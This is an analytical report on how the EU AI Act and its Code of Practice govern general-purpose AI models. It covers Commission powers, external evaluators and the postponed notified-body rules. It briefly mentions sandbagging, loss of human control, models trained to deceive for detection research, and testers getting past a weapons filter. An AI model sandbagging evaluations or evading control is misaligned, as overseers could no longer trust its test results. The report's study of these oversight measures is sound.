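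Article 91 lets the Commission request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that information isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, even if it doesn't suspect the provider of breaking a rule. It may request access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or by further technical means, including the source code.

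The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Because the provider would not choose these experts, this would avoid the problem researchers found in Gujarat, where plants chose their own pollution auditors. But the Commission does not have to order an expert evaluation, whereas plants in Gujarat had to be audited whenever the regulator required it.

The AI Office can't inspect a model provider's premises under these articles. The AI Omnibus provides for on-site inspections of the AI systems that the Office supervises, according to the European Parliament and Council. Notified bodies also have a right of entry. It is strange that the rules for the riskiest models lack this power, because much of what matters about those models, such as who can copy the parameters and how staff respond to a warning, is hard to judge through an API.

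Under Article 93, the Commission can request corrective measures, and a provider that refuses can be fined. The Commission can directly request measures to comply with the documentation rules in Article 53, but it can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is necessary and appropriate. Lawmakers didn't make clear whether the Commission could use that power to stop a first release. A recall would work for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

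Before most of these steps, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under EU market surveillance law.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules for high-risk systems limit fines on small companies to the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such limit. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000 over a high-risk system such as a CV ranker, but up to €15 million over a general-purpose model. Any fine must be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise it.

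The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the Commission's powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the EU market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company in the United States plans a language model with 450 billion parameters and wants to train it on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). For many such models, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

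training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This gives 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 2.7 × 10^25 operations. The company expects to use another 0.3 × 10^25 for synthetic data and fine-tuning, which brings the total to 3 × 10^25. The Commission allows an error of 30%, so the true figure could be between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^25, and that whole range is above the threshold.

The company approves the plan on 11 January, so it must notify the Commission by 25 January. It submits the notice through EU SEND, the secure platform named in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The notice includes the company's estimate to two significant figures and an explanation of the method.

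The main run begins on 1 March on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At half their peak speed, the chips need about 32 days to complete the run, which passes 10^25 operations after about 12 days. A company that counted its two weeks from that point would send its notice in late March, two months late.

The company could contest the classification. At three times the threshold, its model might have been among the most advanced in the world in 2024, but it could be well behind by the time of the notice. The company would need benchmark forecasts to show this. It has to continue its risk assessment in the meantime, because the Commission may reject the argument.

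In April the company's own staff test the model and find that it gives useful help with a dangerous chemical. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and retests the model, but a few attacks still succeed. The company decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, completes its documentation, publishes the training summary and appoints a representative in Dublin. If it has signed the Code, it sends the AI Office a Model Report with its risk assessment; otherwise, it explains how else it complies.

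The company releases the model on 1 July. The AI Office may have asked questions before then, and the company would be wise to answer them, but it doesn't need a certificate or the Office's reply to release the model. If the Office later reads the test results and considers the remaining risk too high, it can evaluate the model and request further safeguards, though millions of people may have used the model by then.

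### The model rules beside notified bodies and internal control

The table compares these rules with the two procedures for the high-risk systems in Annex III.

| | Notified body (Annex VII) | Internal control (Annex VI) | Systemic-risk model (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A biometric system and the provider's quality management system | A high-risk system and the provider's quality management system | A model and the systemic risks from its development, release and use |
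| Yardstick | The requirements for high-risk systems, with harmonised standards where they exist | The same | The duties in Article 55, through the Code, a future standard or other adequate means |
| Assessor | The notified body, or a public authority for some public users | The provider | The provider; the AI Office or its experts may also evaluate |
| Who pays | The provider | The provider | The provider, for its own assessment |
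| Access | Documentation and relevant data; the trained model only as a last resort | Whatever the provider holds | Whatever the provider holds; the AI Office can request documents and access to the model |
| Timing | Before sale, with periodic audits afterwards | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Continuous from the main training run |
| Power to block sale | Yes, by refusing a certificate | None in advance; an authority can act later | No approval needed; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
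| What is published | Usually a database entry with the certificate and declaration of conformity | Usually a database entry with the declaration of conformity | A summary of training content and the model's place on a Commission list |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The same | The same, imposed by the Commission |

The AI Office has stronger powers of access than a notified body, since it can request access to a model simply to investigate a systemic risk, provided it gives its reasons. But it never has to examine a model, whereas a notified body must complete its examination before the company may sell the product.

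The maximum fines are equal, but the fines for giving misleading information differ. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, a company that misleads a notified body or a national authority risks up to 1% of its turnover or €7.5 million, while a model provider that misleads the Commission risks the full maximum of 3% or €15 million. The higher figure makes sense because the Commission depends heavily on what the provider tells it.

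Article 55 doesn't require the provider of a systemic-risk model to publish its evaluations or risk assessment. The provider of a system that ranks CVs must publish the system's intended purpose, basic logic and instructions for use in the EU database, so in this respect the public learns less about the riskiest models. There is good reason to keep parts of the evaluations and risk assessments secret, since a detailed account of how testers obtained a weapon recipe would help others do the same, but this doesn't justify withholding them entirely.

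### Internal use and safety research

Companies can use a model themselves before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. For high-risk systems, the Act clearly covers such use, because it applies when a provider puts a system into service, which includes the provider's own use in the EU. A company that builds a CV ranker only for its own recruiters must go through internal control. If it builds software to identify office visitors remotely by their faces, it may need a notified body.

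For models, Article 2 refers only to placing on the market, which means supplying the model in the EU in the course of business. A model used only inside the company would therefore seem to fall outside the Act. Lawmakers narrowed this gap in recital 97. As the European Commission summarised it in 2024, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but this exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to third parties.

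A laboratory in California might use an unreleased model only to write the code for its next model, which it plans to sell in Europe. The Commission could argue that the older model is essential to that product. The laboratory could reply that it has not supplied the older model to anyone and uses it only in the United States. The Act's articles seem to support the laboratory's position, and neither a recital nor guidelines can extend them. A court might still accept the Commission's reading, because the dangers of theft or loss of control don't depend on whether the model is for sale.

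The company's plans for a model also matter. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release, yet Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from development. The European Commission reconciles the two by applying the duties early to models that the company intends to release. A company that avoids the duties by planning to keep a model internal could later decide to release it, and its past risk assessments would then have gaps that are hard to fill.

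The Act hardly regulates a developer's internal safety research. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, such as a small model that researchers train to deceive them so they can study how to detect deception. No article obliges a developer to do such research or share it with competitors. The internal control and Annex VII procedures don't require it either, since they cover only whether a particular system meets the Act's requirements.

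If a company's own researchers find a way around the safeguards of a model it has released, the company has to include this in its continuing risk assessment. The Commission can request the results under Article 91 if it needs them to judge compliance. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents straight away, but the discovery isn't a serious incident unless it leads to harm or a security breach. Unless the company volunteers the finding or has promised to report it, the AI Office would need to know enough about it to request it.

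## The dispute over external evaluators in the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

The Act lets the provider of a systemic-risk model test it with its own staff, and leaves the details to a code of practice. The code's drafters had to decide whether signatories should still bring in outside testers, and they rewrote the clause in every version between November 2024 and July 2025. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank Interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) described mandatory outside assessment as arguably the most contentious measure in the process.

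### Who wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and sought a balance of gender and geography. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic-risk models, and their chairs were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former MEP Marietje Schaake and the researcher Matthias Samwald.

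The experts began work in October 2024, with legal advice and organisational support from the AI Office. After each draft they collected comments through a survey, met the working groups and held separate workshops for the companies that develop models. The workshops gave these companies more contact with the drafters than most participants had, but the companies didn't write the text. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the survey on the first draft 354 and the survey on the second 336.

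The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks. The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect.

### Four versions of the clause

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have had signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The clause had no exceptions, but it didn't define "sufficient", and a more general sentence above it called for independent assessment only "as appropriate", especially for severe risks. Beside the text, the drafters asked when outside assessment might be unnecessary or counterproductive, who would count as an appropriate evaluator, and how to allow for the "current immaturity of the industry". Signatories would also have sent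 the AI Office their safety report before releasing the model.

The drafters narrowed the clause in the second draft, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024. A signatory would need outside assessors for a particular risk in only two situations. Either it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of systemic-risk models already on the EU market, or it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the work required sensitive national security information. A signatory that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain why in its Model Report.

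The second draft was also the first to specify assessors' qualifications: knowledge of the risk, technical skill, adequate security and independence from the provider. But both conditions for requiring an external assessor depended largely on the provider's opinion of itself, so a company confident in its staff and evidence might never have needed one.

In March 2025 the drafters reversed the default. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required signatories to obtain outside assessments of every systemic risk they had identified, whether or not they had their own experts. The only exceptions were for a model safely derived from an earlier one, or one as safe as another model that met certain conditions. The duty would start on 2 November 2025, to give signatories time to find assessors. A signatory that looked for assessors and found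 none, for example after a public call open for at least two weeks, would have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the change because it made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment, but thought the drafters had considerably weakened the Code's safeguards since the first draft. Some technology industry bodies complained of "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

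In the final text (*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official document), the drafters kept outside testing as the default and removed both the grace period and the separate exemption for safely derived models. They lengthened the example of an adequate search to 20 business days, the four weeks Soder and Oueslati had proposed.

Other changes weakened the rule. Under the third draft, outsiders would have carried out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", whereas the final rule covers only the evaluations, which test the model itself. An outsider who tests whether a model can write malware doesn't necessarily examine how the company estimated the chance of an attack or decided that the risk was acceptable. The drafters also relaxed the comparison with other models. In March, a model could count as similarly safe only if its scores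 on the relevant benchmarks were no higher and it had no additional capabilities. In July, the drafters let companies disregard small improvements that don't materially increase the risk.

| Version | Outside assessment before release | Main exceptions | If the search fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "Sufficient" expert testing, as appropriate | None stated | Not addressed |
| December 2024 | Only for risks the provider can't show to be no greater than existing ones, or can't assess itself | All other risks | Assess internally and explain why |
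| March 2025 | Risk assessment for every identified systemic risk, from November 2025 | Safely derived or similarly safe models | Allow for the added uncertainty |
| July 2025 | Model evaluations for every identified systemic risk | Similarly safe or safer models | Allow for the added uncertainty and justify the absence of an evaluator |

### The case for mandatory assessment

Soder and Oueslati argued that profit and internal conflicts of interest make a company an unreliable judge of its own model. Their best argument was that testers of general-purpose models have great discretion over their methods, which leaves room for bias. A tester who gives a model one attempt at a hacking task will usually find less ability than one who gives it a hundred attempts and a set of software tools. Both can honestly report that they tested the model for hacking, but a company in a hurry to release has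 a reason to prefer the first method.

Soder and Oueslati's historical examples are less convincing. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence against relying on internal testing, but outside auditors approved Enron's and Wirecard's accounts for years. Those two scandals are better evidence that an auditor can fail when the company chooses and pays it, as happened with the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Soder and Oueslati partly addressed this problem by asking the AI Office to accredit and oversee evaluators.

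They also claimed that the EU requires outside assessment in all safety-critical industries and asked how general-purpose models could be exempt if syringes and boilers were not. That claim is too broad, because EU product law lets many manufacturers assess their own goods. Their comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is closer. Lawmakers required the largest platforms to undergo outside scrutiny every year, even though the technology was sensitive and few assessors had experience with it.

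Soder and Oueslati expected outside assessment to help European business too. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a large company's model usually has to accept the terms it is offered. The start-up could learn from independent results how reliable the model is. The cost would be minimal for the few large developers that spend millions or billions on training. Smaller developers would gain from a larger market in testing, because they can't employ specialists in every risk.

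This argument doesn't fit the rule the drafters eventually adopted. External evaluators test for systemic risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so their results would rarely help the maker of a CV ranker find out whether the underlying model favours men. The AI Office gets the full Model Report, but the public gets a summary at most, so a start-up may learn very little from an evaluation done partly for its benefit.

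### The providers' objections

One legal objection was that the Act did not provide for such external audits, as The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out. One answer is that the Code is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the clause can show compliance in another way. That answer was weaker in 2024 than it is now, because the Commission could then have made a code generally valid across the EU. The drafters replied that recital 114 calls for external testing "as appropriate" and that they were specifying when it was appropriate. That reading is reasonable, though it gives companies less choice than the recital does.

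Providers also argued that there were too few capable evaluators. The drafters accepted this from the beginning, which is why they included an exception for providers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. Soder and Oueslati wanted the same exception, but thought providers should otherwise have to use external evaluators, because new evaluation firms will only enter the market if they can expect clients. The exception keeps up demand for evaluators without blocking releases. But it also gives a reluctant provider a reason to search badly, for instance by offering terms that few evaluators would accept.

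Google had raised confidentiality in 2023, and it came up again during the drafting, when some participants worried about evaluators who wouldn't agree to respect trade secrets. In response, the European Commission clarified in the third draft that a provider could refuse such evaluators, even if nobody else was available. Under the final text, evaluators need adequate security, and companies can run background checks on people who may get access to unreleased parameters. These measures reduce the risk of leaks, but each additional person with access to a model version without safeguards still adds risk.

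The last group of objections concerned delay and control. Providers told the drafters that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and feared that it would in effect become an approval requirement. The European Commission explained in the second draft that providers could disagree with an assessor's recommendations and that the Model Report was due only at the time of release. An evaluator who concludes that a model is too dangerous therefore can't stop its release under the Code.

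Delay is a more practical problem. A 20-day public call for evaluators followed by 20 business days of testing would take eight weeks. But a company can look for evaluators while the model is still in training, and it needs time for its own tests anyway, so the added delay could be quite short. If the evaluators found something serious, a longer delay would be justified.

### Public bodies as evaluators

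The evaluator could also be a public body. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical evaluations. A public institute doesn't depend on a developer for income, and it may have access to classified information about weapons, which few companies or private evaluators have.

The drafters moved away from this idea. They named the AI Office as a possible tester in the first draft and also mentioned government bodies in the second. After complaints about the Office's role, they emphasised in the third draft that the Office would not necessarily take part before release and that companies could choose any qualified assessor. Under the final text, companies can use a public institute as an external evaluator but do not have to.

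Capacity was an obvious difficulty. When the Code appeared, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it paid technical staff unusually well by government standards, recruited quickly and had hired experts from the leading developers. Soder and Oueslati also wanted public evaluation capacity, alongside a private market supported by grants and competitions. If the AI Office did the testing itself, it would also have the same conflict of roles as the authorities that both certify and supervise police systems.

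### What a signatory has to do

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing the risks of its models. In it, the signatory defines measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. A tier for cyber offence might begin, for example, where a model can carry out a large attack without human help. The signatory also describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It must complete the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

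The company then identifies the systemic risks of the particular model. It must always examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It also has to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

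For each risk, the company works out how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must draw out at least as much ability as a real attacker could and guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Testers need adequate computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, the chapter treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period.

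The company compares the results with its own criteria, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. The third draft would have required the company to define at least one tier at which it regarded the risk as unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. The final text requires only one tier that the model has not yet reached.

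The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report contains all the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can judge some of the evidence for itself. It also states the conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. The report is due by the time of release, but a company that the Office believes is acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its main reasons straight away. The company normally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months.

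The remaining commitments cover cybersecurity, responsibility within the company, documentation and serious incidents. A company that learns its model was involved in an incident must report it within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within ten days if somebody died.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days. It doesn't have to provide this access for a risk if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

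### When outside evaluators are compulsory

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires qualified independent external evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model for each systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute text contains only two exceptions.

The company doesn't need external evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" on that risk than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must know enough about the reference model. The Code assumes it does if the model is its own, or if it has the model's parameters and other relevant details. The company must also have no reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

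The new model then has to pass three tests in comparison with the reference model:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause this kind of harm.
2. The model scores no higher on short benchmarks of both general ability and ability related to the risk, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe it is.

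A company that uses this exception must justify it in the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete all the steps it skipped.

The other exception applies if the company fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying those it has identified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report how it met the exception's conditions. The chapter doesn't require it to postpone the release or keep searching. The third draft referred to a failure to "identify" assessors rather than "appoint" them, so the new wording may also help a company that found an evaluator but couldn't agree terms. Small companies can ask the AI Office for help, but their size doesn't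 exempt them.

To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see. They can't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. But the company still chooses them, and Appendix 3.5 has no rule on who pays. An evaluation firm that got most of its income from one developer would presumably fail the independence test, but one with ten developers as clients might pass and still have a commercial reason not to upset any of them.

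The company must include any available reports from its evaluators in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether and how their input affected its decision. It also can't store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, which prevents it from studying their questions and training the model to pass.

### A new flagship and a minor update

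The American company in the earlier example notified the Commission on 25 January, started training on 1 March and planned to release its model on 1 July. In this version, it has signed the Code, and the model is a new flagship, far better at science and programming than anything it has sold before. The company must complete its Framework by 22 February.

The company can't use its previous model as a reference because the flagship's general scores are much higher. The flagship therefore fails the second test for every risk, even if it is no better at manipulating people. A competitor's equally capable open model might serve instead, but only if the company had all the information needed to assess that model fully.

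The company therefore opens a public call for evaluators in March, while the model is training. It appoints one evaluator for weapons and cyberattacks and another for manipulation, and gives each 20 business days in May for testing. No qualified evaluator applies to test for loss of control, so the company relies on its own tests for that risk and allows for the uncertainty, perhaps with a wider safety margin.

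If the outside testers get past the chemical weapons filter more often than the company's staff did, the company has to consider this finding and explain in its Model Report how it affected the decision about release. The company could improve the filter and test again. If it decides the remaining risk is acceptable, it can release the model on 1 July even if the evaluator disagrees.

In October the company releases an update that improves the model's Polish. The model's other benchmark scores are unchanged, and the company foresees no new danger. The July version can serve as the reference model, so the company needs no outside evaluator. The company probably doesn't have to update the Model Report either, because its reasons for accepting the risk still hold.

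A small technical change can also have large effects. If the company lets the October model operate a computer for hours without supervision, the model can do much more, even though its parameters stay the same. The chapter lists access to additional tools among the changes that can require a new Model Report. If a new report is needed, the company must repeat the full assessment before release, with outside evaluators unless it can still show that the model is similarly safe. The company makes this judgment itself, and the AI Office may not learn of it until the updated model reaches the market.

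The wording also appears to allow a model that skipped outside testing to become the reference for the next one, as long as it went through the rest of the assessment and has a Model Report. Ten updates with minor gains might then add up to a considerably more capable model that no outsider had tested before release. The third test should prevent this if the company notices that the risk has grown, but a fixed reference model would have been safer.

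### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller firms, and many probably have no systemic-risk model and so aren't currently affected by the rule on evaluators. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the duties for such models.

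Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. An older copy of the European Commission's list has 28 names. Eight of those, none of them a leading developer, have since disappeared from the list, and one new company has joined.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so the rule on external evaluators applies to it in full. It must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that the company said in its announcement that it supports AI safety.

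Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Euronews, it objected that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. The Act still applies to any of their models on the EU market, but these companies have not promised under the Code to use outside evaluators. However, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 Meta joined xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia in a voluntary American commitment that includes independent audits.

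Companies can still sign, since the European Commission set no deadline.

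## Why the notified-body rules were postponed, 2025 to July 2026

The Code of Practice was late, but its drafters finished it before the duties for general-purpose models began. Preparations for the high-risk rules went much worse. Under the 2024 Act, the requirements for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III date, and postponed both sets of requirements.

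Lawmakers postponed the requirements that a notified body would check and the provider's duty to meet them, so for now notified bodies have no compulsory certification to do under the Act. Lawmakers left in place the rules on designating notified bodies, which have applied since August 2025.

### The missing standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament.

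In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure. A draft European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, which collects comments, and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that an AI standard with a positive result in the enquiry can skip the vote, and that the drafters will address the comments in the next version. They called this an exceptional and temporary measure. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union bulletin, reported that CEN and CENELEC also set strict time limits for resolving comments.

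People who don't belong to any standards organisation can comment in the enquiry, so it is the main chance for a union or a civil-rights group to object. Under the shortcut, if such a group finds that a draft tolerates too large a gap in error rates, the drafters may not correct it until after companies have started to rely on the first version. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 for more transparency in how these organisations develop the standards.

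The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, three weeks before the original deadline, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The other standards for the Act were still in development as of October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite and says it isn't specific to any sector, so both the firm with the CV ranker and a maker of medical devices can use it.

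To use internal control instead of a notified body, a face-recognition company needs standards for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. EN 18286 is not enough because it covers the quality management system required by Article 17.

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is an example of how much work remains on the other standards. It describes how a provider should identify hazards, estimate the risks, control them and monitor whether the controls work. Finland collected comments on it from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to the Finnish standards body SFS (*prEN 18228*, 2026). Germany's consultation ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

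EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management standard would reach the Journal between spring and late summer 2027, depending on which country's consultation one counts from. Providers would then have roughly three to seven months to apply it before the new Annex III deadline. This rough estimate relies on a single precedent, and a draft that attracts many objections could take longer.

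### The missing authorities and certifiers

Only bodies that a national authority has verified and designated may carry out assessments under the Act, according to *Notification*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Certifiers in countries that had not appointed this authority had nobody to apply to.

Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate certifiers for AI-enabled medical devices. Germany is home to some of Europe's largest certifiers, but its upper house cleared the national law implementing the Act only around July 2026. In *KI-MIG*, the German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband welcomed the plan to bring market surveillance together at the network regulator and asked for it to be built up quickly.

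The EU institutions had also left gaps. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it was still planning its guidelines on the competence certifiers need and how authorities should designate them. Lawmakers also thought a list of codes was needed to specify which kinds of AI a certifier may assess, but they supplied it only in the Omnibus.

The Omnibus cites delays in setting up conformity assessment but doesn't state how many notified bodies countries had designated, so it gives little indication of the size of the shortage. Readers can check the public list of notified bodies, which Article 35 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep up to date.

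These gaps made each other worse, because each late standard means more biometric companies have to use certifiers. A company launching a face-search product in August 2026 would have legally needed a certificate but might have found nobody allowed to issue one.

### Fixed dates instead of a readiness test

The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. According to a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service, once the Commission confirmed that the tools were available, companies would have had six months to prepare for the Annex III rules and twelve months for the product rules. Without that confirmation, each set of rules would still have started on a final date. Parliament and the Council dropped the confirmation step and kept the final dates.

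| Systems | Start under the 2024 Act | Start under the Commission's proposal | Start under the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

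Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they don't leave the Commission to decide when a law starts. But they can only make the rules start later than they would have under the Commission's plan. If the standards were ready in March 2027, for example, the Annex III rules would have started that September under the Commission's plan, but now they will start in December. The fixed dates also don't protect companies any better against another delay in the standards, because the Commission's plan had the same final dates.

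The delay will also have effects after the new rules start. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. In recital 39, the European Parliament and Council clarified that the exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its face-search software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without a certificate. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private buyers, such as stadiums, have no such deadline. Software companies change their products often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon. Still, the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to bring biometric systems to market under the exemption, and a reason to avoid later improvements that would end it.

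### Easier designation for certifiers

The Omnibus amends Article 28 so that a body that wants to assess both a type of product and the AI in it can submit a single application and go through a single assessment, if the product law provides for such a procedure. The laws on medical devices are the main example. Bodies that already hold a product designation can use the same procedure to add AI. A body with designations under several product laws has to apply only once for an AI designation that covers them all. Article 29 also lets it reuse documents and certificates from earlier designations.

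The single application is sensible, since the authority would otherwise check the same firm's independence and insurance twice. But a specialist that wants to certify only face recognition still has to go through the ordinary procedure, because the single application is tied to the product laws in Annex I.

The Omnibus also clarifies an interim power under Article 43, which lets a body designated under a product law in Section A of Annex I assess the AI in those products before it is designated under the AI Act. When designating the body under the product law, an authority must already have checked that it meets the AI Act's main conditions on independence and competence, including having staff who understand the relevant types of AI. An authority that approved a lift certifier ten years ago had little reason to check for AI expertise, so a strict reading of this condition could exclude many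 experienced bodies, while a loose one would let in bodies that know little about AI.

Bodies that use the interim power must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. According to recital 18, the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the product rules become compulsory. Article 43 gives only the application deadline. If the recital is right, the power is useful mainly to manufacturers that want an early assessment. Authorities would also have half a year to process last-minute applications, and the medical device bottleneck suggests there will be many.

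### Annex XIV and its codes

A designation under the Act allows a body to assess only certain kinds of AI. The new Annex XIV lists codes for these kinds, and a body has to specify in its application which ones it wants to cover. Eleven codes refer to product laws and three to biometric systems. Another eight describe the technology, such as generative AI or systems that process text, and authorities can combine them with a product or biometric code.

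| System | Product or biometric code | Technology code |
|---|---|---|
| Software that searches stadium footage for faces | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, image and video |
| A call-centre tool that infers emotions from voices | AIB 0203, emotion recognition | AIH 0202, signal and audio |
| A surgical robot guided by a camera | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204, image and video |

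The combinations address a weakness in relying on existing certifiers. A firm may know surgical equipment very well but not know how an image classifier fails. With two codes, the authority has to consider both kinds of knowledge. The technology codes are broad, however. AIH 0301 covers all generative AI, from a simple image generator to a system built on one of the most capable models. Agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, falls under a code for emerging technologies not covered elsewhere.

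Annex XIV has no code for recruitment, credit scoring or any other Annex III area outside biometrics. This follows from Article 43, but certifiers therefore can't be designated in those areas, even if they want to prepare early. The Commission can add codes through a delegated act, and would have to do so before it could usefully extend outside assessment to systems like the CV ranker.

### AI in machines, toys and radios

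Lawmakers moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which lists laws on products such as aircraft and cars. Few of the AI Act's rules apply directly to AI in these products. For machinery, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements should reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. A maker of industrial robots will then deal with one law and its certifiers. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the maker can rely on those written for the AI Act.

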